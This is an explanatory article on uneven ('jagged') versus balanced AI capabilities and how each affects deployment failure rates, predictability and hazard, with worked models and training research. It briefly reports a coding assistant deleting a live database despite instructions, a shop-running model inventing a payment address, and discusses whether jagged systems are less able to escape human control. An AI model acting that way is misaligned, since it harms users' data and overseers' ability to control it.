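# Uneven and balanced AI capabilities, and how each affects the predictability and hazard of deployment

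## Uneven and balanced capability, and why people disagree about the risk

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems rarely perform equally well across all tasks and situations. A system that does very well in situations like those in its training data may do much worse in different ones, and a system that beats specialists at one task may fail at another that most people find trivial. Researchers call such systems uneven, or jagged, and disagree about whether unevenness makes them riskier to deploy. Some argue that uneven systems fail in ways nobody thought to check for. Others argue that the weaknesses keep people involved, which limits how much can go wrong.

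### Familiar conditions and new ones

The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, an essay on language models, describes a neural network from 2018 that sorted photographs of skin lesions into benign and malignant with high accuracy. In the training photographs, a ruler often lay beside the malignant lesions but not the benign ones, and the network had learned to treat a ruler as a sign of cancer. Suppose a company now puts this network into a phone app, and people photograph their own moles at home.

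New photographs from the original clinics are *in-distribution* because they come from the same mix of situations as the training data. The home photographs are *out-of-distribution* (OOD) because they differ systematically from that mix in lighting, in camera and in having no ruler. The change from clinic to home is a *distribution shift*, and *robustness* is how well the app's performance holds up across it. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures robustness for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with software tools. It divides accuracy under changed conditions by accuracy under normal ones and caps the result at 1. If the app were right about 90% of clinic photographs and 63% of home photographs, it would score 0.7. A coin toss, right half the time in both places, would score 1, so a system can be robust by this measure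 and still be inaccurate.

A *capability profile* lists a system's performance on each task or under each condition, without averaging the results. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose building such profiles from cognitive abilities, practical skills, or the work people give to models. They call a profile smooth if its peaks and valleys fall where human ones do, and jagged if they don't. If people average 90% on a counting test and 40% on an algebra test, a model with the same two scores is smooth.

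### Uneven across tasks, uneven across conditions

Two things go by the name of unevenness, and writers often run them together.

One is unevenness across tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of 544 questions that most people find easy. One question shows a picture and asks how many coffee mugs in the foreground have no steam rising from them. The answer is four. Models from several companies get it wrong, even though AI has reached gold-medal level at the university programming world finals.

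The other kind of unevenness is across conditions, where a model does the same task well in one setting and badly in another. Researchers at Apple added an irrelevant remark to simple arithmetic word problems, such as that five of the kiwis someone had picked were smaller than average. Every model they tested in 2025 did substantially worse. Kelly and colleagues looked for the same weakness in newer models by writing several versions of each question, with names changed, clauses reordered or the picture laid out differently. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but their chance of getting all four versions of a question right, four times each, averaged about 86%.

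The team kept only questions that at least one model had answered incorrectly, so the results don't show how common such mistakes are in ordinary use. Human testers also made mistakes, answering 91% of the original questions correctly. If a model that is right 97% of the time made its mistakes at random, it would get through sixteen tries without an error only about 61% of the time. The actual figure is much higher, which means that the failures are concentrated on particular questions.

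A system can be uneven across tasks without being uneven across conditions, and vice versa. A pocket calculator does arithmetic reliably almost anywhere but can't do anything else, so it is very uneven across tasks and hardly uneven across conditions. The skin-check app has a single task and is uneven only across conditions. The difference matters for testing because a developer can list tasks and score each one, but nobody can list every kind of lighting, camera and phrasing a system will encounter.

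The two often share a cause, though. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, an economist's model of why people do or don't adopt AI, puts all possible questions on a line, with similar questions close together. Scattered along the line are points where the AI knows the correct answer. Between two such points, *a* and *b*, it has to interpolate. If the true answer wanders at random from one question to the next (Gans assumes Brownian motion, the standard mathematics of a random walk), the expected squared error at a question *x* is

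(*x* − *a*)(*b* − *x*) / (*b* − *a*).

The error is zero at the known points and largest halfway between them, where it equals a quarter of the gap's length. A gap of length 2 has a maximum error of 0.5, and a gap of length 8 has a maximum error of 2. Switching from algebra to counting mugs is a long move along the line and rewording a question is a short one, but either can end in the middle of a wide gap. *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, by Dubach, quotes a talk in which Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, made the same point less formally. He said that models "fly" on the kinds of problem in their training and struggle outside that distribution.

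Thin coverage in the training data can't be the only explanation, because the skin network was trained on plenty of pictures of cancer but learned the wrong cue from them.

### Where the word "jagged" comes from

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that getting a computer to play checkers at an adult level was comparatively easy, while giving it the perception and mobility of a one-year-old was difficult or impossible. This became known as Moravec's paradox. The word "jagged" came later, in a September 2023 working paper by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, Ethan Mollick and others on an experiment with 758 management consultants. They used the term "jagged technological frontier" to describe how an AI system may easily do one task but be unable to do another that looks equally hard to a person. The study was formally published in March 2026, according to Harvard Business School's *Back to the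 Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026).

Karpathy gave the idea its other common name, "jagged intelligence." O'Toole (2026), in *Phrase*, a note to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, traces the term to Karpathy's post of July 25, 2024, which gave the example of a model that couldn't identify the larger of 9.11 and 9.9. Mollick replied within three minutes to point out the earlier paper, and Karpathy conceded that it might have been the source. Karpathy did add a contrast with people, saying in remarks that appear in The Irish Times' *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate* (2026) that human abilities are highly correlated and improve together from birth to adulthood. Jagged systems are so confusing to deal with because people are used to judging one skill by another.

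The usual examples of uneven capability go out of date quickly. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) tested Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, and found that its jaggedness no longer consisted of simple errors or hallucinations. Asked to recreate a famous literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941, the model produced a website that was accurate but joyless, then a childish game. It could fix each problem in minutes once Mollick complained, but it had not noticed any of them itself.

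### Predictability and hazard

*Predictability* is how well someone can say in advance which inputs a system will fail on. *Hazard* is the expected harm from those failures, which depends on how often they happen and how bad they are.

Average accuracy hides both how predictable an agent's failures are and how severe they are, as Rabanser and colleagues point out. Two agents may each fail at a tenth of their tasks, one always at the same sort of task and the other at random. One failure may be a badly formatted answer, while another deletes somebody's files. To account for severity, they borrow a formula from safety engineering that defines risk as the probability of a violation multiplied by its expected severity. On their scale, a low-severity violation counts 0.25 and a high-severity one counts 1, so an agent that commits one high-severity violation in a hundred tasks carries the same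 risk as an agent that commits four low-severity ones, though few people would be indifferent between the two. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes agent failures as heavy-tailed, meaning that most are benign and some are catastrophic, so much of the hazard can come from failures that a short test will miss.

An old-fashioned industrial robot arm with no sensors is both predictable and dangerous. It swings along the same path whether or not someone is standing there, so anyone who has watched it for a minute can tell when it would hurt a person.

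The small shop that Anthropic had its model Claude run from an office fridge is an example of the reverse case. *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, a talk by Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University, lists some of what happened. Claude passed up an offer of $100 for drinks that cost $15. It invented a payment address, so customers' money couldn't reach it. It sold metal cubes at a loss, and told one customer that it would be waiting by the shop in a navy blazer and a red tie. Nobody could have predicted that list of failures, but the only damage was some lost income.

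Predictability and hazard do affect each other. People know where the robot arm will swing, so they can reduce the hazard by putting a fence around it. The fridge shop was erratic but safe, because there was very little it could break. An equally erratic system with more access can do the kind of damage seen in another case that Rabanser and colleagues cite, in which a coding assistant from the company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to.

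### What "balanced" can mean

A balanced system performs at a similar level across tasks and conditions. An uneven system can become balanced by getting worse where it is strong or better where it is weak, and the results are very different. The figures below are invented, and the average assumes that familiar and new conditions come up equally often.

| System | Familiar conditions | New conditions | Average |
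|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven | 95% | 55% | 75% |
| Balanced, same average | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Balanced, same peak | 95% | 95% | 95% |

Both balanced systems are perfectly smooth. The jaggedness index that Morris and colleagues propose, a single number for the spread of a profile, would likewise be zero for a model equally worse than people at everything and for one equally better. Yet the 95/95 system is more capable than the uneven one, because it performs as well in familiar conditions and better in new ones.

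Systems can also improve without becoming more balanced. Gans compares an AI system's knowledge to a bridge on pylons, with short spans of 2 meters and long ones of 8. Doubling the number of pylons shortens the spans to 1 and 4 meters. Every part of the bridge is safer, but the long spans are still four times as long as the short ones. In *The Shape of AI*, Mollick discusses the writer Tomas Pueyo's argument that human ability is mostly fixed while AI's is growing, so an AI system may one day be better than any person even at the things it is relatively bad at. Mollick doubts it will be that simple, because some gaps, such as the inability to learn new tasks permanently, may prove hard to close.

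Much of the disagreement about unevenness comes from switching between these comparisons. People who say balance would make AI safer often have the 95/95 system in mind, and a good part of that gain comes from a better system making fewer mistakes. People who say balance would make AI more dangerous are usually thinking of what the same system could do without human help. Both arguments are about a more capable system rather than the shape of the profile as such. To isolate the effect of shape, we have to hold the average fixed and compare the 95/55 system with the 75/75 one. The balanced system then has weaker peak abilities for anyone to misuse and doesn't get suddenly worse when conditions change, but it makes more errors in familiar conditions. Its failure rate is steady, but it may still be impossible to predict which quarter of the inputs it will get wrong.

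### The two views

Those who see unevenness as a danger worry about unexpected failures. People who see strength in one area tend to assume competence in the next, and with AI that inference fails. The Irish Times quotes Gans: "There are gaps, and we don't always know where the gaps are." The output is little help in finding them, since, as Harvard Business School says of the consultants' experiment, professionals get no obvious signal that a task has crossed the frontier. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) says that an organization must either have people check everything, which uses up much of the time saved, or accept a risk it can't assess. The worry grows as the system's strongest abilities improve. Morris and colleagues describe a "Golem Problem", in which a system has superhuman ability in a narrow field but too little common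 sense to use it safely, and might pursue a narrow objective without anticipating the consequences.

Some people see unevenness as a safeguard because it leaves a system dependent on humans. Morris and colleagues also suggest that a very jagged system may be a specialist that can't carry out a complicated plan across several fields without people to bridge its gaps, so it arguably poses less risk of escaping human control than a smooth one. Planning a biological attack, for example, takes both reasoning and subject knowledge, and a serious weakness in either gets in the way. People already fill such gaps in ordinary work. Mollick describes a team that used GPT-4.1 to reproduce and update twelve systematic reviews of medical research in two days, a job that would normally take about twelve work-years. The job still needed an expert, partly because the system could not email the original researchers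 to ask for unpublished data. Toner thinks such human-AI combinations may last a good while, and finds this encouraging for methods that constrain and monitor powerful systems without assuming that they will do what people want.

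## How a performance gap becomes a deployment failure rate

An uneven system's failure rate depends on how often it encounters the conditions it handles badly. A simple example with invented numbers shows how this works and what a company would need to know to choose between an uneven system and a balanced one.

### Two systems for the same job

System U, the uneven one, fails on 1% of familiar inputs and 50% of new ones. System B, the balanced one, fails on 6% of both. Let *q* be the share of inputs that are new. U's overall failure rate is the average of its two rates, weighted by how often each condition comes up:

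0.01 × (1 − *q*) + 0.50 × *q* = 0.01 + 0.49*q*

If 2% of inputs are new, U fails 2.0% of the time, a third as often as B. If 30% are new, U fails 15.7% of the time, far more often than B. The two systems fail equally often when about 10% of inputs are new.

The 0.49 in the formula is the gap between U's two failure rates, so every extra percentage point of new inputs adds about half a point to its overall rate. A company that knows only that *q* is somewhere between 2% and 30% can't say whether U will fail 2.0% of the time or 15.7%. It can say that B will fail 6% of the time without knowing *q* at all. (This is true by stipulation here. With a real system, the company would have to test B in new conditions to find out that it does equally well there.)

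So B's failure rate is easier to predict, but U's individual failures are easier to predict if someone can tell new inputs from familiar ones. Out of 1,000 inputs at *q* = 30%, U fails on 150 of the 300 new ones and 7 of the 700 familiar ones, so 96% of its failures are on new inputs. Identifying the new inputs doesn't help predict B's failures, because B is equally likely to fail on either kind.

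If a monitor recognizes 90% of new inputs and hands them to a person who never makes a mistake, only a tenth of the new inputs still reach U. This example also assumes that the monitor never raises a false alarm on a familiar input, although real monitors do. At *q* = 30%, U then fails on 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 0.1 × 50% of all inputs, or 2.2%. The uneven system now fails less often than B, even if B gets the same monitor.

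| Share of new inputs | U alone | B alone | U with monitor | B with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.0% | 6.0% | 1.1% | 5.9% |
| 10% | 5.9% | 6.0% | 1.4% | 5.5% |
| 30% | 15.7% | 6.0% | 2.2% | 4.4% |
| 60% | 30.4% | 6.0% | 3.4% | 2.8% |

The monitor helps B little because the person mostly takes over inputs that B would have got right anyway. At *q* = 30% the person handles 27% of all inputs, and choosing that 27% at random would help B just as much. B becomes the better system again only when more than about 53% of inputs are new, and by then the person handles nearly half of all inputs.

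At *q* = 30%, though, the monitor must catch about 73% of new inputs for U to do as well as B with the same monitor.

### What the two-system model leaves out

The person in the example makes no mistakes, costs nothing and is always available. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that the cost of automating work is falling faster than the cost of verifying it, so verification becomes the bottleneck. If the company's reviewers can handle only 10% of all inputs, then at *q* = 30% U has to handle the remaining 20% that are new, and its failure rate goes back up to 10.7%. Reviewers are also most likely to be overloaded when conditions change, because that is when the monitor flags the most inputs.

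The model treats *q* as fixed, but people can change it. An attacker who knows U's weak spots can send it only new inputs, and U will fail on half of them. Ordinary users who learn where U is weak may stop giving it those tasks. The model also gives the system one try at each input, which leaves out repeated tries and tasks with many steps.

Finally, the deployment failure rate leaves out harm from systems that work well. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the economist Jones (2026) gives the example of a bad actor using an AI system with superhuman software skills to hack the financial system or a virology lab. A system that failed less often at software engineering would make such harm more likely.

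### The exposure effect

Real work consists of many tasks, each with its own error rate, so two categories are rarely enough. A benchmark, which is a standard set of test problems, contains those tasks in some proportion, and a company's own work contains them in another. The difference between the error rate the company gets and the one it read about is

deployment error − benchmark error = the sum over tasks of (share in use − share in benchmark) × error on that task.

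Gans (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, calls this gap a predictable "exposure effect". If a system has error rates of 1%, 1%, 1% and 37% on four tasks, its average error rate is 10% on a benchmark that weights the tasks evenly. For a company with 70% of its work in the fourth task and 10% in each of the others, the error rate is 26.2%. Compared with the benchmark, the fourth task adds (0.70 − 0.25) × 37, or 16.65 percentage points, and the other three each subtract 0.15.

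A second company, with 70% of its work in the first task and 10% in each of the others, will see an error rate of 4.6%. The 10% score that both companies read was too high for this company and too low for the first. A balanced system with a 10% error rate on every task would have a 10% error rate at every company, because the differences in task shares add up to zero and cancel out when the errors are equal.

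The two-system model is a special case of this, with two tasks and a benchmark that contains no new inputs. U scores 1% on the benchmark, and the exposure effect adds 0.49*q*.

A company can correct for the exposure effect if it knows its own mix of tasks and the system's error rate on each. Gans therefore recommends that AI providers report performance by task category, so that customers can reweight the results to match their own mix, which they can't do with the single figure of 10%.

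Some evidence suggests that benchmarks differ a lot from actual work. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, collected 43 benchmarks for AI agents, containing 72,342 tasks, and used a language model to match samples of them to a US government database of occupations. Most fell under computing and mathematics, which accounts for 7.6% of US employment. About 88% of management work is digital, but only 1.4% of the benchmark examples concerned management. Legal work made up 0.3%, and architecture and engineering 0.7%. Wang and colleagues think this is largely because benchmark designers prefer tasks that are easy to specify and have results that are easy to check.

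Employment figures show where people work, which may not be where they use AI. A software company might find these benchmarks quite representative. The study also covers only half of the formula, because it doesn't measure whether agents make more errors in the neglected fields. That seems likely, since benchmarks also influence what developers train agents to do, but it would have to be checked field by field.

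### Gans's model of users who can't see where the AI is reliable

Gans's two titles belong to the same paper, so the two versions shouldn't count as independent support for each other. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, which introduced the line of questions and the bridge on pylons, appears in RePEc's *nep-ain New Economics Papers* (2026) as National Bureau of Economic Research working paper 34712. By June 2026, Gans had given it a new title and abstract, and the argument had changed. In the January version, users always meet more error than a benchmark suggests. According to the later abstract, whether they do depends on which tasks an organization uses AI for most.

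The January version works out what the AI is worth to a user whose questions are equally likely to fall anywhere along the line. A perfect answer is worth 1 to the user, not using the AI is worth 0, and an answer with squared error *e* is worth

1 − *e* / *T*,

where *T* is the user's tolerance for error. *T* is low when mistakes are expensive or hard to check. The crucial assumption is that users know the AI's overall quality but can't see how large the error is on the question in front of them.

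Such users are worse off than the average gap suggests. The bridge's two spans are 2 and 8 meters long, an average of 5 meters. But someone walking across spends 80% of the way on the long span, so the average weighted by distance walked is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8, or 6.8 meters. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. The average error within a gap is a sixth of the gap's length, so a benchmark that tests each span equally will show an average error of 0.83, while users will experience an average of 1.13. An organization that tolerates an average error of up to 1 would adopt the AI based on the benchmark, and its workers would then lose 0.13 per question on average.

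Users' average error is (1 + CV²) times the benchmark's, where CV (the coefficient of variation) is the standard deviation of the gap lengths divided by their mean. Evenly spaced points have a CV of 0, so the benchmark matches users' average error. Points scattered at random, as Gans assumes, have a CV of 1 however many there are, so users' average error is twice the benchmark's.

With a tolerance of 1, a user who can see the error on each question would rely on the AI only along the whole 2-meter span and within 1.17 meters of either end of the 8-meter span. That covers just 43% of questions, but it raises the average payoff from −0.13 to 0.24. Gans calls seeing these errors calibration, but the user benefits from being able to tell good answers from bad ones, which other researchers call discrimination.

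Gans's formulas can also isolate the effect of unevenness by comparing this bridge with one with the same number of pylons spaced evenly, 5 meters apart. The table gives the average payoff per question. "Blind" users rely on the AI for everything, and "sighted" users rely on it only where doing so is worthwhile.

| Tolerance for error | Even, blind | Uneven, blind | Even, sighted | Uneven, sighted |
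|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (high stakes) | −0.67 | −1.27 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0.17 | −0.13 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 2 (low stakes) | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.58 | 0.43 |

Blind users always do better on the even bridge. For sighted users, the uneven bridge is just as good at a tolerance of 1 and slightly better at 0.5, because a stretch where all the answers are accurate helps when only very accurate answers are worth using. At a tolerance of 2, every answer on either bridge is worth using, so sighted users have nothing to avoid and do better on the even bridge. In this model, most of the harm from unevenness in high-stakes work comes from users not being able to see it.

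The model has some further implications for blind users:

- They may get nothing from a better system. A blind user who has sensibly declined to use the AI gains nothing from an improvement that is too small to change that decision.
- Benchmarks may reward the wrong improvements. Adding a pylon in the middle of the 8-meter span would cut users' average error from 1.13 to 0.60, while adding one in the middle of the 2-meter span would only cut it to 1.10. A benchmark that tests each span equally would show the same improvement either way, from 0.83 to 0.56.
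- Workers may rely on the AI too much. Delegating a task saves the worker effort, and in Gans's model the employer doesn't count that saving, so some workers delegate tasks that the organization would rather they did themselves.

Users can learn where the AI is reliable by checking its answers, but how fast they learn depends on how far each check generalizes. Someone who fills in the same template every day can learn quickly, but open-ended tasks may need many checks. Gans also describes an "abstention trap", in which users avoid a kind of task because the AI used to fail at it, get no new evidence, and so may never find out that a later version can do it.

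All of this is theory, and the result that users always do worse than the benchmark depends on two questionable assumptions. The first is that users' questions are spread evenly along the line. In practice, people probably ask most often about common subjects, which the training data also covers best, so an ordinary user might get better results than a benchmark full of obscure questions would predict. The second is that benchmarks test each gap equally, and many don't. The exposure formula is safer to use because it doesn't depend on either assumption.

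### Why severity matters

So far every failure has counted the same, but hazard also depends on severity.

At the break-even point, where about 10% of inputs are new, U and B both fail on about 60 inputs in every 1,000. But about 51 of U's failures happen in new conditions, compared with 6 of B's. If a failure in familiar conditions does 1 unit of harm and a failure in new conditions does ten, U does about 519 units of harm and B about 115.

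For example, if the skin-check app's network misses a cancer in a clinic, the dermatologist who also looks at the mole may well catch it. At home nobody else looks, so the same mistake can delay treatment for months. Home use is more dangerous because it lacks this safeguard and because the network's task is harder there.

A system with a low failure rate can therefore still be seriously hazardous. When only 2% of inputs are new, U fails a third as often as B, but it does more harm overall if a failure in new conditions is more than about 5.6 times as bad as one in familiar conditions.

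Severity can also undo the benefit of the monitor. With 30% new inputs and the monitor in place, U fails half as often as B. But if the monitor lets through a tenth of new inputs and failures in new conditions are ten times as harmful, the two effects cancel exactly. Per 100 inputs, U then does 15.7 units of harm and B does 6, the same figures as their failure rates without a monitor.

If the most harmful failures instead happen in familiar conditions, U's 1% failure rate there is a big advantage, and its weakness elsewhere may hardly matter. Hazard therefore depends on whether a system's weak spots coincide with the situations where mistakes do the most harm.

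Severity can also matter because one large error may be worse than several small ones. Gans represents this by subtracting an extra term, proportional to (*e* / *T*)², from the user's payoff. Suppose one system makes no error on 90% of questions and an error of 5 on the rest, while another makes an error of 1 on every question. The uneven system has the lower average error, 0.5 against 1. If the extra term has a weight of 1, a user with a tolerance of 10 gets 0.925 from the uneven system and 0.89 from the even one. For a user with a tolerance of 2, the payoffs are 0.125 and 0.25 respectively. The uneven system is the better choice only for users with a tolerance above 3, who are harmed less by mistakes.

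*Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026) includes a similar penalty. It models a jagged AI's skill as varying randomly from task to task, where 1 is perfect, and measures loss as the square of the shortfall from 1. An AI whose skill is 0.9 on half its tasks and 0.5 on the other half has an average skill of 0.7, but its average loss is the same as that of an AI with a steady skill of about 0.64.

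In both models, the penalty for unevenness comes from squaring the error. Squaring is reasonable for something like a drug dose, where a tenfold error is much more than twice as bad as a fivefold one. It makes less sense where a wrong answer does the same damage however wrong it is, as when a clerk sends a letter to the wrong address.

Rare, severe failures are also hard to find by testing. Suppose only one input in 1,000 is new, and a failure on a new input is 1,000 times as harmful as a failure on a familiar one. New inputs will then account for about 98% of the expected harm from U, but a test on 500 randomly chosen inputs has a 61% chance of including none of them. Gans suggests that evaluators report a test of rare, severe failures separately from the average score, along with a measure of how much performance varies between tasks.

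## Why training leaves weak regions beside strong ones

Training adjusts a network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until its answers to the training examples are good on average. Rare kinds of input hardly affect that average, so a network can score very well without being able to handle them.

*How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities* (Bhatia, 2026) describes a small language model trained on a million solutions to the 15 puzzle, in which the player slides numbered tiles into order on a four-by-four grid. Each example listed a scrambled board and then the moves that solved it. The model solved 2,998 of 3,000 random boards that were not in its training data. But on a board one move away from the solution, it made a few wrong moves and then tried to move a tile that couldn't move. It also failed on a board that was already solved, and gave its first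 mistakes a probability of over 97%.

Only about one in three million random boards is within 20 moves of the solution, so probably none of the million examples started that close. The model had still made the last move correctly thousands of times, because every solution ends by passing through a nearly solved board.

Thin coverage of this kind is what Gans's line of questions describes, but weak spots have other causes as well.

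### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but stops doing so later. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour et al., 2020) describes a case much like the ruler in the skin-lesion photographs. Doctors often draw in surgical ink around a lesion they think is cancerous, and networks trained on photographs with these markings came to rely heavily on the ink.

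The ink is a very good clue because it records a doctor's opinion, which may draw on things the photograph doesn't show, such as how the mole has changed over the past year. A network that uses the ink will do well on other photographs from the same collection, but badly at its actual job of helping to decide whether a mole is suspicious before any doctor has marked it.

Suppose a network relied on ink alone, and a company used it in the home skin-check app. Home photographs have no ink, so the network would classify every mole as harmless. If 1% of the moles were cancerous, it would be right 99% of the time and miss every cancer.

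Ordinary training doesn't favor the lesion over the ink, since using either one reduces the error. A system can learn a wrong aim in a similar way if that aim coincided with the right one during training. Shortcuts are at least fairly predictable once found. When a clue is this strong, most networks trained on the same photographs will use it, so an engineer who finds the problem in one network knows to check the others.

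### Equally good models that fail differently

Training data often doesn't determine which features a network will use. One network might identify objects mainly by color and another mainly by outline, and nobody would notice the difference until a new camera distorted the colors. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure *underspecified* when it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training domain. Such models may behave very differently outside that domain.

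Researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, on the same photographs, changing only the random seed, which sets such things as the starting weights and the order of the examples. On ordinary test photographs, the copies' accuracy averaged about 76%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated photographs, the average fell to about 20% and the standard deviation rose to about 2.4 points. Changes in brightness produced a much smaller spread, so accuracy varied far more between copies under some new conditions than others. The researchers found similar problems in networks that detect eye disease in retinal photographs, when the photographs came from a type of camera missing from the training data.

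Newer and larger systems still behave like this. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) compares six copies of a speech recognizer built on a language model, again with different seeds. The copies' word error rates differed by at most 0.04 points on LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings that served as the familiar condition, but by up to 8.57 points on Common Voice, for which volunteers record themselves. The copy with the best LibriSpeech score was the worst on Common Voice. Three copies of a system whose text-generating part was four times as large differed by at most 0.06 points on LibriSpeech and by up to 2.66 points on Common Voice. The smaller spread on Common Voice may come from comparing fewer copies, since three runs will usually show a smaller spread than six.

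Underspecification harms predictability more than it harms average performance. A company that picks one of the six speech recognizers at random can expect the average error rate of the six, which may be acceptable. But it can't tell from the LibriSpeech scores whether it has a good copy or a bad one, and the copy with the best score was in fact the worst of the six.

Retraining a system can also change its weak spots, even with the same data and method, so what a team spent months learning about one version may not apply to the next. Testing several separately trained copies in new conditions would reveal these differences, at least in the conditions tested, but a developer who can afford to train its largest model only once has no other copies to compare.

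### Rewarding what is easy to check

Developers usually finish training a language model with reinforcement learning. The model attempts many tasks, and training strengthens whatever produced the rewarded attempts. A simple program can give the reward in mathematics by comparing the model's final answer with the known one, and in coding by running the code the model wrote. No such program can check whether a letter of condolence is tactful. If developers put most of their effort into tasks with checkable answers, mathematics and code should pull ahead of other skills, which would fit Karpathy's remark that models "fly" on the kinds of problem they trained on. Several teams have tested this prediction since 2025.

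*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 publicly available models with their versions from before reinforcement learning. Accuracy rose by an average of 2.87 points in the fields the training covered and fell by an average of 3.19 points in other fields. These averages depend a lot on a few extreme cases. One coding model gained 30.12 points in its own field and lost 23.31 elsewhere. If all 18 models count equally, that model accounts for more than half of the average gain and about 40% of the average loss.

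The 18 models also differed in many other ways, so the team trained three of its own, each starting from the same small model and using 40,000 problems. Training on mathematics helped with code and vice versa, but neither helped with less structured subjects such as law, finance and medicine. Training on those subjects did help with mathematics and code.

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) got a more encouraging result in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* when they trained a 14-billion-parameter model only on mathematics problems and rewarded correct answers. Its average score rose by 26 points on mathematics tests, by 21 on other reasoning tests and by 7.5 on tests that need little reasoning. When they instead trained the same model to imitate a stronger model's solutions, its mathematics score still rose, but its average on the tests that need little reasoning fell from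 46 to 29 or 21, depending on the style of the solutions. So the damage to other skills may come from the training method as well as the choice of subject.

In both studies, even the neglected skills had tests with right answers. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) also tested open-ended conversation. They trained copies of a 4-billion-parameter model on 5,000 prompts each, varying the type of prompt and the source of the reward separately. The prompts were mathematics problems, everyday chat requests or a mixture. The reward came either from a program that checked the answer or from a reward model, a network trained to predict which responses people prefer. The table gives some of the results, in percent. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard are conversation tests in which a judge compares the model's responses with another model's.

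| Training | Mathematics (MATH500) | Code (HumanEval) | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, checked answers | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Half mathematics, half chat, reward model | 78.6 | 81.1 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Training on checkable mathematics improved conversation, but much less than training on chat did. More surprisingly, the chat-trained model was about as good at mathematics and code, although it was never rewarded for matching a known answer. The mathematics-trained model did slightly better on the hardest competition problems, 14.3% to 11.7%. In these experiments, the mathematics-trained model was weak at conversation because its training hadn't rewarded conversation, not because strong mathematics required that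 weakness.

The judge in the conversation tests was a language model, and it may share some of the reward model's biases. A second judge gave lower scores throughout but still put the chat-trained model well ahead. All of these studies used models far smaller than the leading ones, and developers of leading models often combine both kinds of reward.

Results conflict on how training in one subject affects another. In the experiment by Yin and colleagues, mathematics training raised the coding score by 24 points, but *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) reports that it often makes coding worse. The data used to train a model before reinforcement learning may be part of the explanation. According to *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025), mathematics, code and science benefit from training on other subjects because the model learned a lot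 about them in earlier training. Logic, simulation and tables are rarer in the earlier data and improve mainly when the model is trained on them directly.

In *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation*, Shu and Wei (2026) try to turn the general idea into a theorem. They measure how strongly each training step pushes on each capability, and call a capability's share of the total push its "optimization energy". They assume that no step makes any capability worse and that the gain from a unit of energy stays between fixed limits. From this they conclude that concentrating energy on a few capabilities must lead to uneven gains.

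That conclusion needs the stronger assumption that a unit of energy produces the same gain throughout training. Suppose one skill gets 80% of the energy in the first half of training and 40% in the second, and another skill gets the rest. If each unit of energy produces three times as much gain in the second half, both skills gain equally, even though the first skill received 50% more energy overall.

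Their measure of jaggedness is also based on gains instead of levels. It classes the mathematics-trained model of Huan and colleagues as jagged because its gains were so unequal. But the model's averages on the three groups of tests rose from 28, 30 and 46 to 54, 51 and 53. Scores on different tests aren't strictly comparable, but if anything its scores became more even.

### Intermediate steps that a network only partly learns

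Many tasks involve a step whose result matters only because a later step uses it. If training scores only the final answer, a network may learn the earlier step just well enough to get most answers right.

Tsiokos (2026), in *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, built a game to study this. Each board has five slots, and four weights land in them. The weights in each slot are added up, but only the total in slot 1 affects what happens next. A total of 12 or less makes the board low, 24 or more makes it high, and anything in between makes it neutral. A high board turns a hidden switch on, a low board turns it off, and a neutral board leaves it alone. While the switch is off, the next board has a 1/2 chance of being low and a 1/4 chance each of being neutral or high. While it is on, the chances of low and high are swapped. The network is given the boards in order and has to output the probabilities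 for the next one.

Tsiokos trained very small networks, with about 40,000 parameters, on the prediction alone. The networks learned the part of the addition that the prediction required. A simple classifier applied to a trained network's internal state could recover the total for slot 1 on 97–98% of boards, up from 26–37% before training. For the other four slots, its success rate fell from 24–37% to 5–10%. A more flexible classifier could still recover those totals about 38% of the time, so the information hadn't disappeared completely.

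The networks' average error was tiny. Tsiokos then tested them on sequences built so that up to eight neutral boards followed a high or low one. The worst error was about 0.25, which is the error a network would make if it had the switch exactly the wrong way round. Eight neutral boards in a row come up by chance only once in 65,536 tries, so mistakes on long neutral runs hardly affect the average.

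The networks also misclassify individual boards. Tsiokos tested three later networks on all 24,435 possible sets of totals, and they got 58, 328 and 87 wrong. More than 90% of these mistakes were on boards where the total for slot 1 was within 1 of a cutoff, although fewer than 4% of all boards are that close.

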